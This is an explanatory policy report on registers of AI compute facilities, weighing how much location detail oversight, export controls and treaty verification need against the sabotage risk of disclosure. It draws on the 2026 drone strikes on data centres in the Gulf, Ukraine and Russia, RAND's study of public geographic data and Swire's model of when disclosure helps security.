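# Disclosing the locations of secure AI compute facilities: sabotage risk, aggregation and sharing with trusted parties

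## What is a register of AI compute facilities, and why would it record locations?

A register of AI compute facilities is an official record of AI chips or the sites that hold them. A government, an international body or a chip maker might keep it, and it might be open to everyone or only to a handful of officials. Researchers have proposed such registers because the most capable AI systems need very large amounts of hardware, which has a physical location. The register's holder can use it to investigate whether smuggled chips have reached a country under embargo, which companies could train a very large system, or whether another state is keeping a promise to limit such training. Inspectors need to know where a site is to visit it, but a saboteur or spy may be able to use the same information.

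### Chips, data centres and security

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images and AI researchers took up around 2010–2012. Training, the stage in which a system learns from data, takes more computation than any other part of AI development. Training the largest systems often takes thousands of chips joined into a cluster, a set of machines that works as one. Developers usually keep a cluster in one large data centre, a building with the power, cooling and network connections to run it, because machines that are far apart communicate less efficiently.

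Hardware is attractive to regulators because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model. A few firms also dominate the main steps in making chips, and a cluster of thousands draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. Computing power is also easy to count. Since chips differ in speed, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

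A secure AI compute facility is a site with many AI chips whose operator or government protects it against theft, spying or attack. Every commercial data centre has locks and guards, so "secure" is a matter of degree. The protected assets include the chips and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives security a role in oversight as well. If weights cannot leave a data centre, monitors who watch it closely can account for every copy of the model in use.

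### A register of chips or a register of sites

A register of AI compute facilities has an entry for each site, listing its operator, capacity and location. A register of chips has an entry for each chip or batch, which somebody updates whenever the chip changes hands. Recording the location is close to being the main purpose of a facility's entry, whereas a chip's location is a detail that changes when the owner moves it.

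Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect chips to be more reliable to track. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch than secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many data centres, so that no single site need look suspicious.

A register of chips can reveal as much as a register of facilities if its locations are exact enough. Sorting 40,000 chip entries by street address, for example, would produce a list of facilities with the capacity of each. A government that would never publish a list of its secure sites could therefore disclose them through a chip register.

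### Levels of location detail

"Location" can mean anything from a country to a single hall. Take an invented operator, Tarn Compute, with 40,000 H100-equivalents in the equally invented country of Norland. Its register entry could take any of these forms:

| Level | How the entry reads | What an official can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Tarn Compute, 40,000 H100-equivalents, Norland | Check Norland against a list of permitted destinations |
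| Region | The same, Eastern Province, Norland | Compare declared capacity with the province's power supply |
| Town | The same, Hafby, Eastern Province | Tell this site apart from the operator's others |
| Address | The same, 12 Mill Lane, Hafby | Send an inspector |
| Building | 12 Mill Lane: Hall B, 24,000; Hall C, 16,000 | Count the chips hall by hall against the declaration |

The operator's name and the capacity are separate columns, so a register could make either less precise, or omit it, and still give the exact location. A register can also store a more precise location than it shows to most readers. For example, its keeper may have the address on file while most readers see only the country.

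### How much detail each purpose needs

To enforce export controls, officials need the least detail about location, at least to begin with. The United States forbids or restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers route them through third countries. To detect that, an official has to know which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". An auditor checking stock at the buyer's approved site also needs an address, as does an investigator who suspects that the chips have left it. The licensing office and its auditors can hold that address without showing it to anyone else.

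For domestic oversight, a register mainly needs to record who operates the compute and how much they have, because a national regulator can demand documents from the operator and ask for an address when it wants to visit. Recording locations still helps the regulator notice when two companies, such as a landlord and a tenant, have both declared the same data hall.

A treaty between rival states asks for far more. Scher and Thiergart assume that the party most likely to cheat is a government with large resources, and they describe a low-tech procedure that could start at once:

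- The state declares its AI chips, or monitors record new chips as they leave the factory.
- Foreign inspectors visit the data centres and count what is there.
- They install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

All of this requires more than a country name. Inspectors need the address to get there and the specific building to count properly. They may also need a long list of sites, since a state that wanted to break a limit on training could spread the work over many modest ones. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even relatively small data centres might need monitoring, and they use 5,000 chips to illustrate a small-to-medium amount. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to come at random or at very short notice, because an operator with a warning can move the evidence off-site. Inspectors therefore need the address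 well beforehand.

Chips that report their own position might lower the requirement, since they can reveal only a general location. But Scher and Thiergart think this method would probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

Verifying a treaty between rivals requires the most exact entries, and it is also the purpose for which the reader may be an adversary. One government's detailed list goes to inspectors whom the other government has at least helped to choose. By contrast, an export-control office reads entries about its own country's products, and a domestic regulator reads entries about companies under its own laws.

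### The main proposals

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed an international AI chip registry as a possible policy for increasing visibility, their word for a government's ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI. The same category includes compulsory reports from cloud providers and AI developers. They presented the registry as an illustration rather than a recommendation, and the paper's nineteen authors differ widely on which of the listed policies they would want. They also named leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information as a risk of governing AI through hardware, and proposed entirely exempting small-scale computing. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, assessed chip registration as a national policy in the same year.

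Scher and Thiergart examined the question in terms of verification, with the United States and China as their main example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI-safety organisation where Scher works, went further in 2025 with a draft international agreement that would have states move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that monitors can watch. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so the declaration would be a nearly complete map of a country's AI hardware, though the low threshold would also push owners to consolidate, which would shorten the list of sites.

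### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States came closest to a domestic register with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. The reports had to cover "the existence and location of these clusters" and the total computing power in each.

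Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second in training AI. An H100 can perform roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15, depending on the number format, so the threshold was roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. That is several thousand times the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, and very few sites would have met it in 2023. The order did not specify how precise the reported location had to be.

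Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report locations.

### What is law at the end of 2026

The federal measures that have followed concern chips abroad. An interim Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that rent computing power in third countries instead of importing chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides a restricted company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access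 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. This is a control on who uses the chips, and the most important location is the country where the customer has its headquarters.

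The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as reports are filed, but law firms differ on who has to file them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the duty to the exporter, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the recipient, who must report monthly. Some host countries also want their own records. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

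The Chip Security Act would come closest to a register, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by the end of November lawmakers were circulating revised language for the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unnamed people told Eastland in interviews that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include it. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

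The requirement has become looser since Cotton's version, which would have required every exported AI chip to have a means of location verification within 180 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, allows a year and requires only a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Remote checks of a chip's position would satisfy it, but so might periodic on-site audits or regular statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could therefore learn that a chip is not in China without learning where it is.

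Both versions also say that Commerce "may" keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, which could form the basis of a register. Under the House amendment, Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Neither version defines "location", so Commerce could record either a country or a specific building. The House amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. If Commerce used the power in full, its record would cover facilities in other countries but none in the United States.

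The list would not be public. The House amendment takes its confidentiality terms from the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls. Commerce must withhold the information it collects through licensing, reporting duties or investigations, even in response to freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Commerce must give the information to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request. The committee may disclose confidential material only if the full committee decides that secrecy harms the national interest. Agencies that enforce export controls share the information among themselves, and other federal agencies can receive it case by case.

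Commercial tracking may arrive before the statute. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, whose business is renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track its processors' locations for American government audits.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, counters that the government record should be compulsory because it could be very useful for verifying a treaty later. It would give inspectors a starting count of exported chips. But it would leave out American sites, which a treaty partner would also want to see. The confidentiality terms in the U.S. Code provide for sharing entries with Congress, its audit office and federal agencies, but set out no procedure for passing them to a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

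## Have data centres been attacked, and how did the attackers find them?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres in 2026, and some of those sites stayed out of service for months. Before that, the best-known case was a plot by one man in Texas, which the FBI stopped in 2021. None of the three governments is known to have explained how it found the buildings. Most of the available evidence is about how much anyone could have learned about each site beforehand.

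### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates, while a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026)). According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service were among the customers that reported disruption (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

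AWS divides each of its data centre regions into physically separate zones. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones and one zone in Bahrain offline. On 30 April AWS announced that neither region could support customers' applications (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). Sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. That month AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities, though it said that most customers had resumed work in other regions (Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

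In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed another strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the IRGC described the strike as retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. The claim is hard to check by looking for an outage, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been impaired since March.

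Amazon does not usually say how many data centres it has, AP reported, and names only the broad regions that contain them. In the Gulf, those regions roughly correspond to countries. But two direct hits in separate zones suggest that Iran knew where particular buildings were.

The IRGC has said why it attacked the sites but not how it found them. It said it chose the Bahrain facility because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that data centres of this size are hard to hide. Iran could have used satellite images, informants, the local press or a commercial directory, but no public evidence favours one of these over another.

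The Bahrain case is weaker evidence that Iran knew a building's exact location. AWS described a near miss, but TradingPedia's *Iran-Linked Media Flags Big Tech Sites as Regional Targets* (2026) attributes the damage to debris from a strike on something else. If the debris account is right, the data centre may not have been the target, and the IRGC may have claimed accidental damage as a deliberate hit.

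### Iran's published list

Later in March, Tasnim, a news agency tied to the IRGC, listed about 30 sites in the Middle East belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and called them Iran's "new targets in the region". According to TradingPedia, Tasnim chose many of them for their role in developing AI or coordinating cloud services, and four offices for allegedly supplying military bodies with infrastructure.

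The list included the two Emirati data centres that drones had hit on 1 March, but it appeared after those strikes, so it is not evidence of how Iran found them. Many of the other entries were ordinary company offices, which are easy to look up. According to Mediafax's *Marile companii americane din domeniul tehnologiei sunt potențiale ținte ale Iranului*, which cites CNN, the accompanying post argued that Iran's legitimate targets were widening as the conflict became a war on infrastructure. The list is therefore better evidence of what Iran wanted to threaten than of what information it needed to locate its targets.

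The threats continued after the fighting paused. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He also said Iran had identified a list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*.

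Some Americans who disliked having a data centre near their homes responded by sending in the addresses of local facilities. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reported suggestions from four states. People who live near a large data centre generally know it is there, and a confidential register cannot stop them from telling others.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

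Ukrainian drones struck a data centre in occupied Prymorsk early in the year (Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase*), and a Russian attack damaged one in Kyiv on 2 July. Russia began attacking data centres systematically in September. Its strikes on 23 September disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*.

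There is no agreed count of the sites, but press reports and Russian statements name at least six operators whose data centres Russia hit or claimed to have hit in under a week. The damage varied greatly:

- One attack destroyed the data centre that housed the Ukrainian infrastructure of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. MiroHost could not say when its services there would return.
- Cosmonova, which carries video for broadcasters, reported damage on 25 September and a second hit the next day that put its data centre out of operation. Several media outlets had to suspend broadcasts or lost their video players (Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*).
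- Datagroup, a telecoms company, also had a data centre damaged on 25 September, but it said that all its services kept running from backup sites (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026)).

Russia's defence ministry named several of its targets after hitting them. It alleged that one centre handled internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry and that another served Ukraine's security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify either claim, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian infrastructure. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports a similar statement about two more operators on 27 September. The coverage mentions no Russian or Ukrainian list of data centres published before the attacks.

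The ministry also did not say how it had located the buildings, though this may not have been difficult. Some of the centres were in office buildings in the middle of Kyiv, and several internet and hosting companies kept equipment in premises that other firms ran. Many customers, technicians and neighbours would therefore have known where those centres were. Russia also claimed to know which government bodies sent their traffic through each centre, which was less public information.

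### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud service and the YandexGPT language model. Drones hit three of its five large data centres in four days.

| Date | Region of Russia | Effect on the site | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Ryazan | Fire; operations suspended | Two |
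| 9 October | Kaluga | Several modules disabled | None reported |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One |

The third strike alone disrupted more than 80 services, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. By 29 October Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, though not every feature (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026)). Some key functions may have been unavailable for as long as three weeks, and other features for longer. Yandex's services recovered much faster than Amazon's Gulf regions, but 2.84% of the data that customers had stored in Yandex's cloud was permanently lost. The company blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer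 data* (2026)). Drones hit about five Russian data centres that month, including in later strikes on the bank Sberbank and the internet company VK, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit a data centre. The Ryazan site shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian arms industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said that either or both could have been the target. Events over the next few days made it much less likely that the data centre was hit by accident. President Zelensky, asked about the attack, said that Ukraine always responds in kind to strikes on its data centres (Kyiv Independent's *Third Yandex data center in Russia shut down following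 reported drone attack*), and two more Yandex sites were on fire or offline by 11 October.

Yandex had been far more open than Amazon. In 2021 it said publicly that the Ryazan site held two of its three AI supercomputers (NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*), and the regional governor promoted the complex in 2022. After the strikes, Yandex removed its data centres in four regions from its own mapping service, according to Free Press Journal. Ukraine could have found the sites from company publicity and a commercial map. It is not known whether it did, and it had other ways to find them, having spent years striking refineries and arms plants deep inside Russia.

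Russian authorities do believe that maps can help attackers. Before the data-centre strikes, a Moscow court ordered Yandex to remove or retouch detailed images of an oil refinery, finding that they made it "extremely vulnerable to enemy weapons" (online.ua's *They were scared of Ukrainian drones*). Ukraine had already attacked the refinery four times by then. The order covered images of individual parts of the plant, which are much more precise than an address, so it has little bearing on a register that lists only facilities' locations.

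### Cloud sites and AI sites

Most of the data centres in these cases sold ordinary cloud or internet services, but the same building can also do AI work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

The Yandex sites come closest to a secure AI compute facility, because the company trained its language model on the supercomputers there. After the first strike, Yandex declined to say whether those machines were damaged. The supercomputers were small by current standards. TechRadar reports peak capacities totalling about 70 petaflops. At the rated speed of their Nvidia A100 chips, that is fewer than 4,000 chips, or a little over 1,000 H100-equivalents. The 2023 US reporting requirement would have applied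 only to clusters roughly 50 to 100 times as large.

None of the reports describes an attack on a site where a leading developer trains its most capable models. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to become such a site. Secrecy is unlikely to protect it. The original plan covered ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Emirati state news agency has released photographs of the construction.

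Nobody has reported an attack on a facility that a government had tried to conceal, so we can learn little from past attacks about the sites for which a location entry would reveal the most.

### Small groups and the Pendley plot

The attackers so far have been states at war, which can use satellites, informants and long-range weapons. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), security consultant John Bekisz says that data-centre operators had long worried about domestic and foreign terrorism, but that protection against missiles had not been the top priority.

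According to the U.S. Justice Department, Seth Aaron Pendley, of Wichita Falls in Texas, planned in early 2021 to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He believed that its servers supported the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies, and he hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. A member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum to the FBI in January. Agents arrested him in April after he collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee. He pleaded guilty in June 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison that October.

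The department's announcement of the charge does not say how Pendley found the site. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and their existence is no secret there. Pendley chose his target without a government register. He needed help to obtain explosives, and asking for it led him to an undercover agent.

States can also act covertly, outside an open war. In late September 2026 a ground station near Warsaw for the Starlink satellite internet service caught fire. Poland's digital minister said much pointed to Russia but he could not yet be certain (The Insider's *Россия усилила удары по дата-центрам и объектам связи Украины*). The station is not a data centre, and the cause of the fire remained unproven. If it was sabotage, it suggests that a hostile government may send a few people instead of drones, and those people may have no better information than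 Pendley had.

### The leaked Amazon list

In October 2018 WikiLeaks released an internal Amazon document from late 2015 that gave the addresses of more than 100 data centres in nine countries. WikiLeaks also put the sites on a map. The release comes close to a natural experiment in publishing a register, because anyone could download the addresses for free and they covered a large part of the world's biggest cloud company.

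No attack has been publicly traced to the leaked list. The Justice Department's announcement about Pendley does not mention it, although the list covered northern Virginia and had been online for more than two years when he was choosing a target. The list cannot explain the Gulf strikes either, because it was compiled years before Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati region in 2022.

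That is mildly reassuring about publishing addresses in peacetime, but the evidence is weak. Attacks on data centres were very rare before 2026 with or without a list, and an attacker who had used the list would have no reason to say so. The list also dates from a period when few governments saw data centres as targets. If WikiLeaks had published an up-to-date version in February 2026, the companies on it would have had good reason to worry.

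### Would a register have changed the outcome?

The threat to data centres is real, but these cases do not show that a register would have made the attacks easier or more likely. None of the reports mentions an attacker using an official register. Drones hit sites belonging to both Amazon, which had named little more than the country, and Yandex, which had advertised what its sites contained. Withholding the address did not provide much protection, at least for large commercial buildings in a war between states.

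The known attacks don't show that a register is harmless, because they include only sites that attackers found. If Iran or Ukraine looked for a facility and couldn't find it, or left it alone because its purpose was unclear, there was no strike for newspapers to report. The known cases therefore lean towards conspicuous buildings, where a register would have helped attackers least.

A register also contains more than locations, and an entry that gives the operator and the number of chips could help an attacker choose among buildings that are already visible from the road. For that purpose, the number of chips might be more sensitive than the address. Iran and Russia both justified strikes by naming the military customers that a site supposedly served, and Tasnim picked out sites for their role in AI.

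## How much does a more detailed location entry help an attacker?

A more detailed entry's value to an attacker depends mostly on how easily they could have found the site without it. An official address adds almost nothing if the site is a vast campus visible in satellite photographs, but it may be the main thing the attacker lacks if the site is a few thousand chips behind an unmarked door in an office block.

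Added risk is the risk to a site when an attacker has the register entry, minus the risk from what the attacker could have learned anyway. It is the right measure of a register's harm because most of the total risk may exist whether or not anyone keeps a register. A government therefore needs to know the added risk when deciding whether to write down an address, though it still needs the total to decide how much to spend on guards and air defence.

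### A worked example

Take an invented site with invented numbers. Over some fixed period there is a 0.02 chance that somebody sets out to attack it. An attacker who finds the site has a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful attack costs 1,000 units. The expected loss is then:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attacker finds the site × chance of success once there × loss

If the attacker is certain to find the site, the risk is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 units.

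Suppose a site is conspicuous, so an attacker has a 0.99 chance of finding it unaided. The risk without an entry is 9.9 units, and the entry adds 0.1. If the site is instead disguised and the unaided chance is only 0.05, the risk without an entry is 0.5 units, and the entry adds 9.5. Both sites end up with the same total risk of 10 units, but the entry adds 95 times as much risk to the disguised one.

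The same sum works for each level of location detail. The chances of discovery in this table are also invented:

| Most exact detail in the entry | Conspicuous site: chance of discovery | Added risk | Disguised site: chance of discovery | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 0.99 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Country | 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Region | 0.99 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Town | 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
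| Address | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Building | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5 |

For the disguised site, disclosing the town and address does most of the harm, while disclosing the country and region does very little. This would vary with geography. In a town with only one industrial estate, the town's name helps an attacker nearly as much as an address. In a city-state, naming the country narrows the search as much as naming a town does elsewhere.

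The building row adds nothing here because an attacker with the address has already found the site. Knowing which hall holds the chips could still raise the attack's chance of success or the damage it does, but the example holds both fixed.

### RAND's study of public maps and data

The closest thing to a measurement of added risk is *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American federal agencies had taken some maps and databases offline in case terrorists used them. RAND examined how much the government's public data could help an attacker.

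RAND assessed whether each dataset was useful and unique. A dataset was useful if it would help someone choose a target, find it or plan the attack. It was unique if the attacker could not easily get the same information elsewhere, including by going to look at the site. Information that is not unique adds little risk, even if it looks alarming.

The researchers identified 465 federal programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographic information, and picked out 629 datasets that seemed likely to contain something sensitive. RAND's data specialists first thought that 493 of them, or 78%, might be relevant to an attacker. Then colleagues who had studied what attackers need went through the same datasets, and the numbers fell sharply:

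- None contained information that an attacker could not do without.
- 36 datasets (5.7%) were potentially useful.
- Four (0.6%) were both potentially useful and hard to replace from other sources.

An oil platform off California shows why so few passed both tests. A federal website gave its position, but so did commercial nautical charts and the county's map, because ships need to avoid it. A scuba-diving magazine had also published a picture of it.

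RAND also found that information on a target's location was abundant, while current details of its layout and security, which an attacker also wants, were scarce. It advised officials to look more closely at any public source that contained those details. By that standard, a hall-by-hall inventory deserves more caution than the address of a well-known data centre, which is a minor disclosure.

By the time of the study, agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets from public view. RAND rated 35 of those as having low significance or less, and suggested reconsidering the restrictions. Officials in a hurry had apparently withheld much information of little use to attackers.

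These figures do not carry over directly to a register of secure AI compute facilities. RAND studied data that agencies had published, excluding anything classified or withheld for security reasons, so its sample would not have included a site whose existence the government concealed. It also left out the risk that someone might combine several harmless datasets into a sensitive one. The figure of four is uncertain because RAND could not open two of those datasets, which were password-protected.

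RAND made an exception to its reassuring view of location data for places where infrastructure is vulnerable in a way that is not obvious or widely known. A disguised facility with a large share of a country's AI chips would nearly fit that description.

Later evidence suggests that attackers do use public geographic data, which RAND had thought would probably not be their first choice. A US intelligence report on Google Earth, obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, noted several incidents in which terrorists or irregular forces reportedly used the service to plan or carry out attacks. But we can't tell from these incidents how much the images added to the risk, because we don't know whether the attackers would have failed without them.

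### When does disclosure help the defender?

RAND asked what disclosure does for attackers. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, also asked what it does for defenders. He wanted to explain why computer-security specialists and soldiers hold opposite views on disclosure. The specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safer when outsiders can inspect its design, while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships".

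Both can be right, because disclosure has two separate effects. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 article in which Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side. The names in this table are his, but he was not writing about AI, so the two examples with data centres are not:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
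| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the address of a famous data-centre campus | Open source: the design of an encryption method |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the address of a disguised data centre | Information sharing: a warning about a new software flaw |

Strangers can find mistakes in a published encryption method and report them to the designer, but a published address gives them nothing to fix. A fire service or power company may need to know where a site is, but the operator can tell them privately. Location entries therefore belong in the left-hand column. Because disclosing them does little for the site's security, it has to be justified by oversight or verification.

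*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), compares secrecy to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it can tell others where to step. Secrecy therefore works better against a first attack than against repeated ones. A defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones.

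The operator of a data centre cannot quickly restore the secrecy of its location by moving it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that builders can take one of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but far too slow to restore a secret. A government that shares a disguised site's address has to assume that the disclosure will last as long as the building, so it cannot try out a detailed register for a year and then take the information back.

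Swire also argues, according to CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, that secrecy does little when attackers can probe a system easily and makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible. Satellite images have made it easy to search for very large sites. Finding a disguised hall may still take informants or people on the ground, who cost more than satellite images and may get caught.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that what attackers already know differs from what is public, which complicates any estimate of added risk. A foreign intelligence service may have an address that no newspaper has printed, in which case disclosure adds less risk than it seems to. An official list might add more risk from a small group that doesn't know about a free database experts use every day.

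### What is already public

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, runs the most detailed free source, the Frontier Data Centers Hub. It launched the hub in November 2025 and released the satellite images it had commissioned along with the data (Epoch AI, 2025). According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the hub began with 13 of the largest American sites, which accounted for about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the capacity that chip makers had delivered. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

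Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff learn of sites from news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research. They then study commercial images, building permits and company statements, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Anyone can download the results as a spreadsheet. The work now extends to China, where secrecy is greater. Epoch AI published a report on a Huawei data centre there in November 2026.

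Other sources give more locations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions company directories, websites that compile them and an atlas from a national laboratory, though these sources vary in completeness and accuracy. It also describes a private service from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which uses satellite images and sells the results to companies. A state that wanted a target list could start with the data that investors buy.

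Outside the United States, the public record is broader but much less exact. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries. It draws on country-by-country searches of news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. Each project's core entry gives its country, year of announcement, project type and ownership and, where possible, its intended use, investment and number of GPUs.

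The public dataset has large gaps. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and the number of GPUs was not public for most of them. They warn that some governments deliberately underreport sensitive projects such as supercomputers, and that Chinese projects are especially likely to be missing. An official register with a complete row for each of these projects would give an attacker a good deal of information that the public dataset lacks, even if it named only the country.

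### Which sites can still be hard to find?

Large sites are much harder to hide, mainly because they use so much electricity. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Such a site needs a very large grid connection or its own power plant, and rows of cooling equipment that are clearly visible from above.

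A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts. Its building will appear in satellite images but could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. A site with 1,000 H100s needs 1.4 megawatts and could fit on a floor or two of an office building. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so the same computing capacity can now fit into a less conspicuous site.

Intelligence services have more to work with than pictures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have them and the police locate existing chips by combining many kinds of evidence:

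- supply-chain records and power consumption
- secret intelligence and open sources
- mandatory reports from owners
- whistleblowers
- challenge inspections, in which one party asks at short notice to see a suspected site

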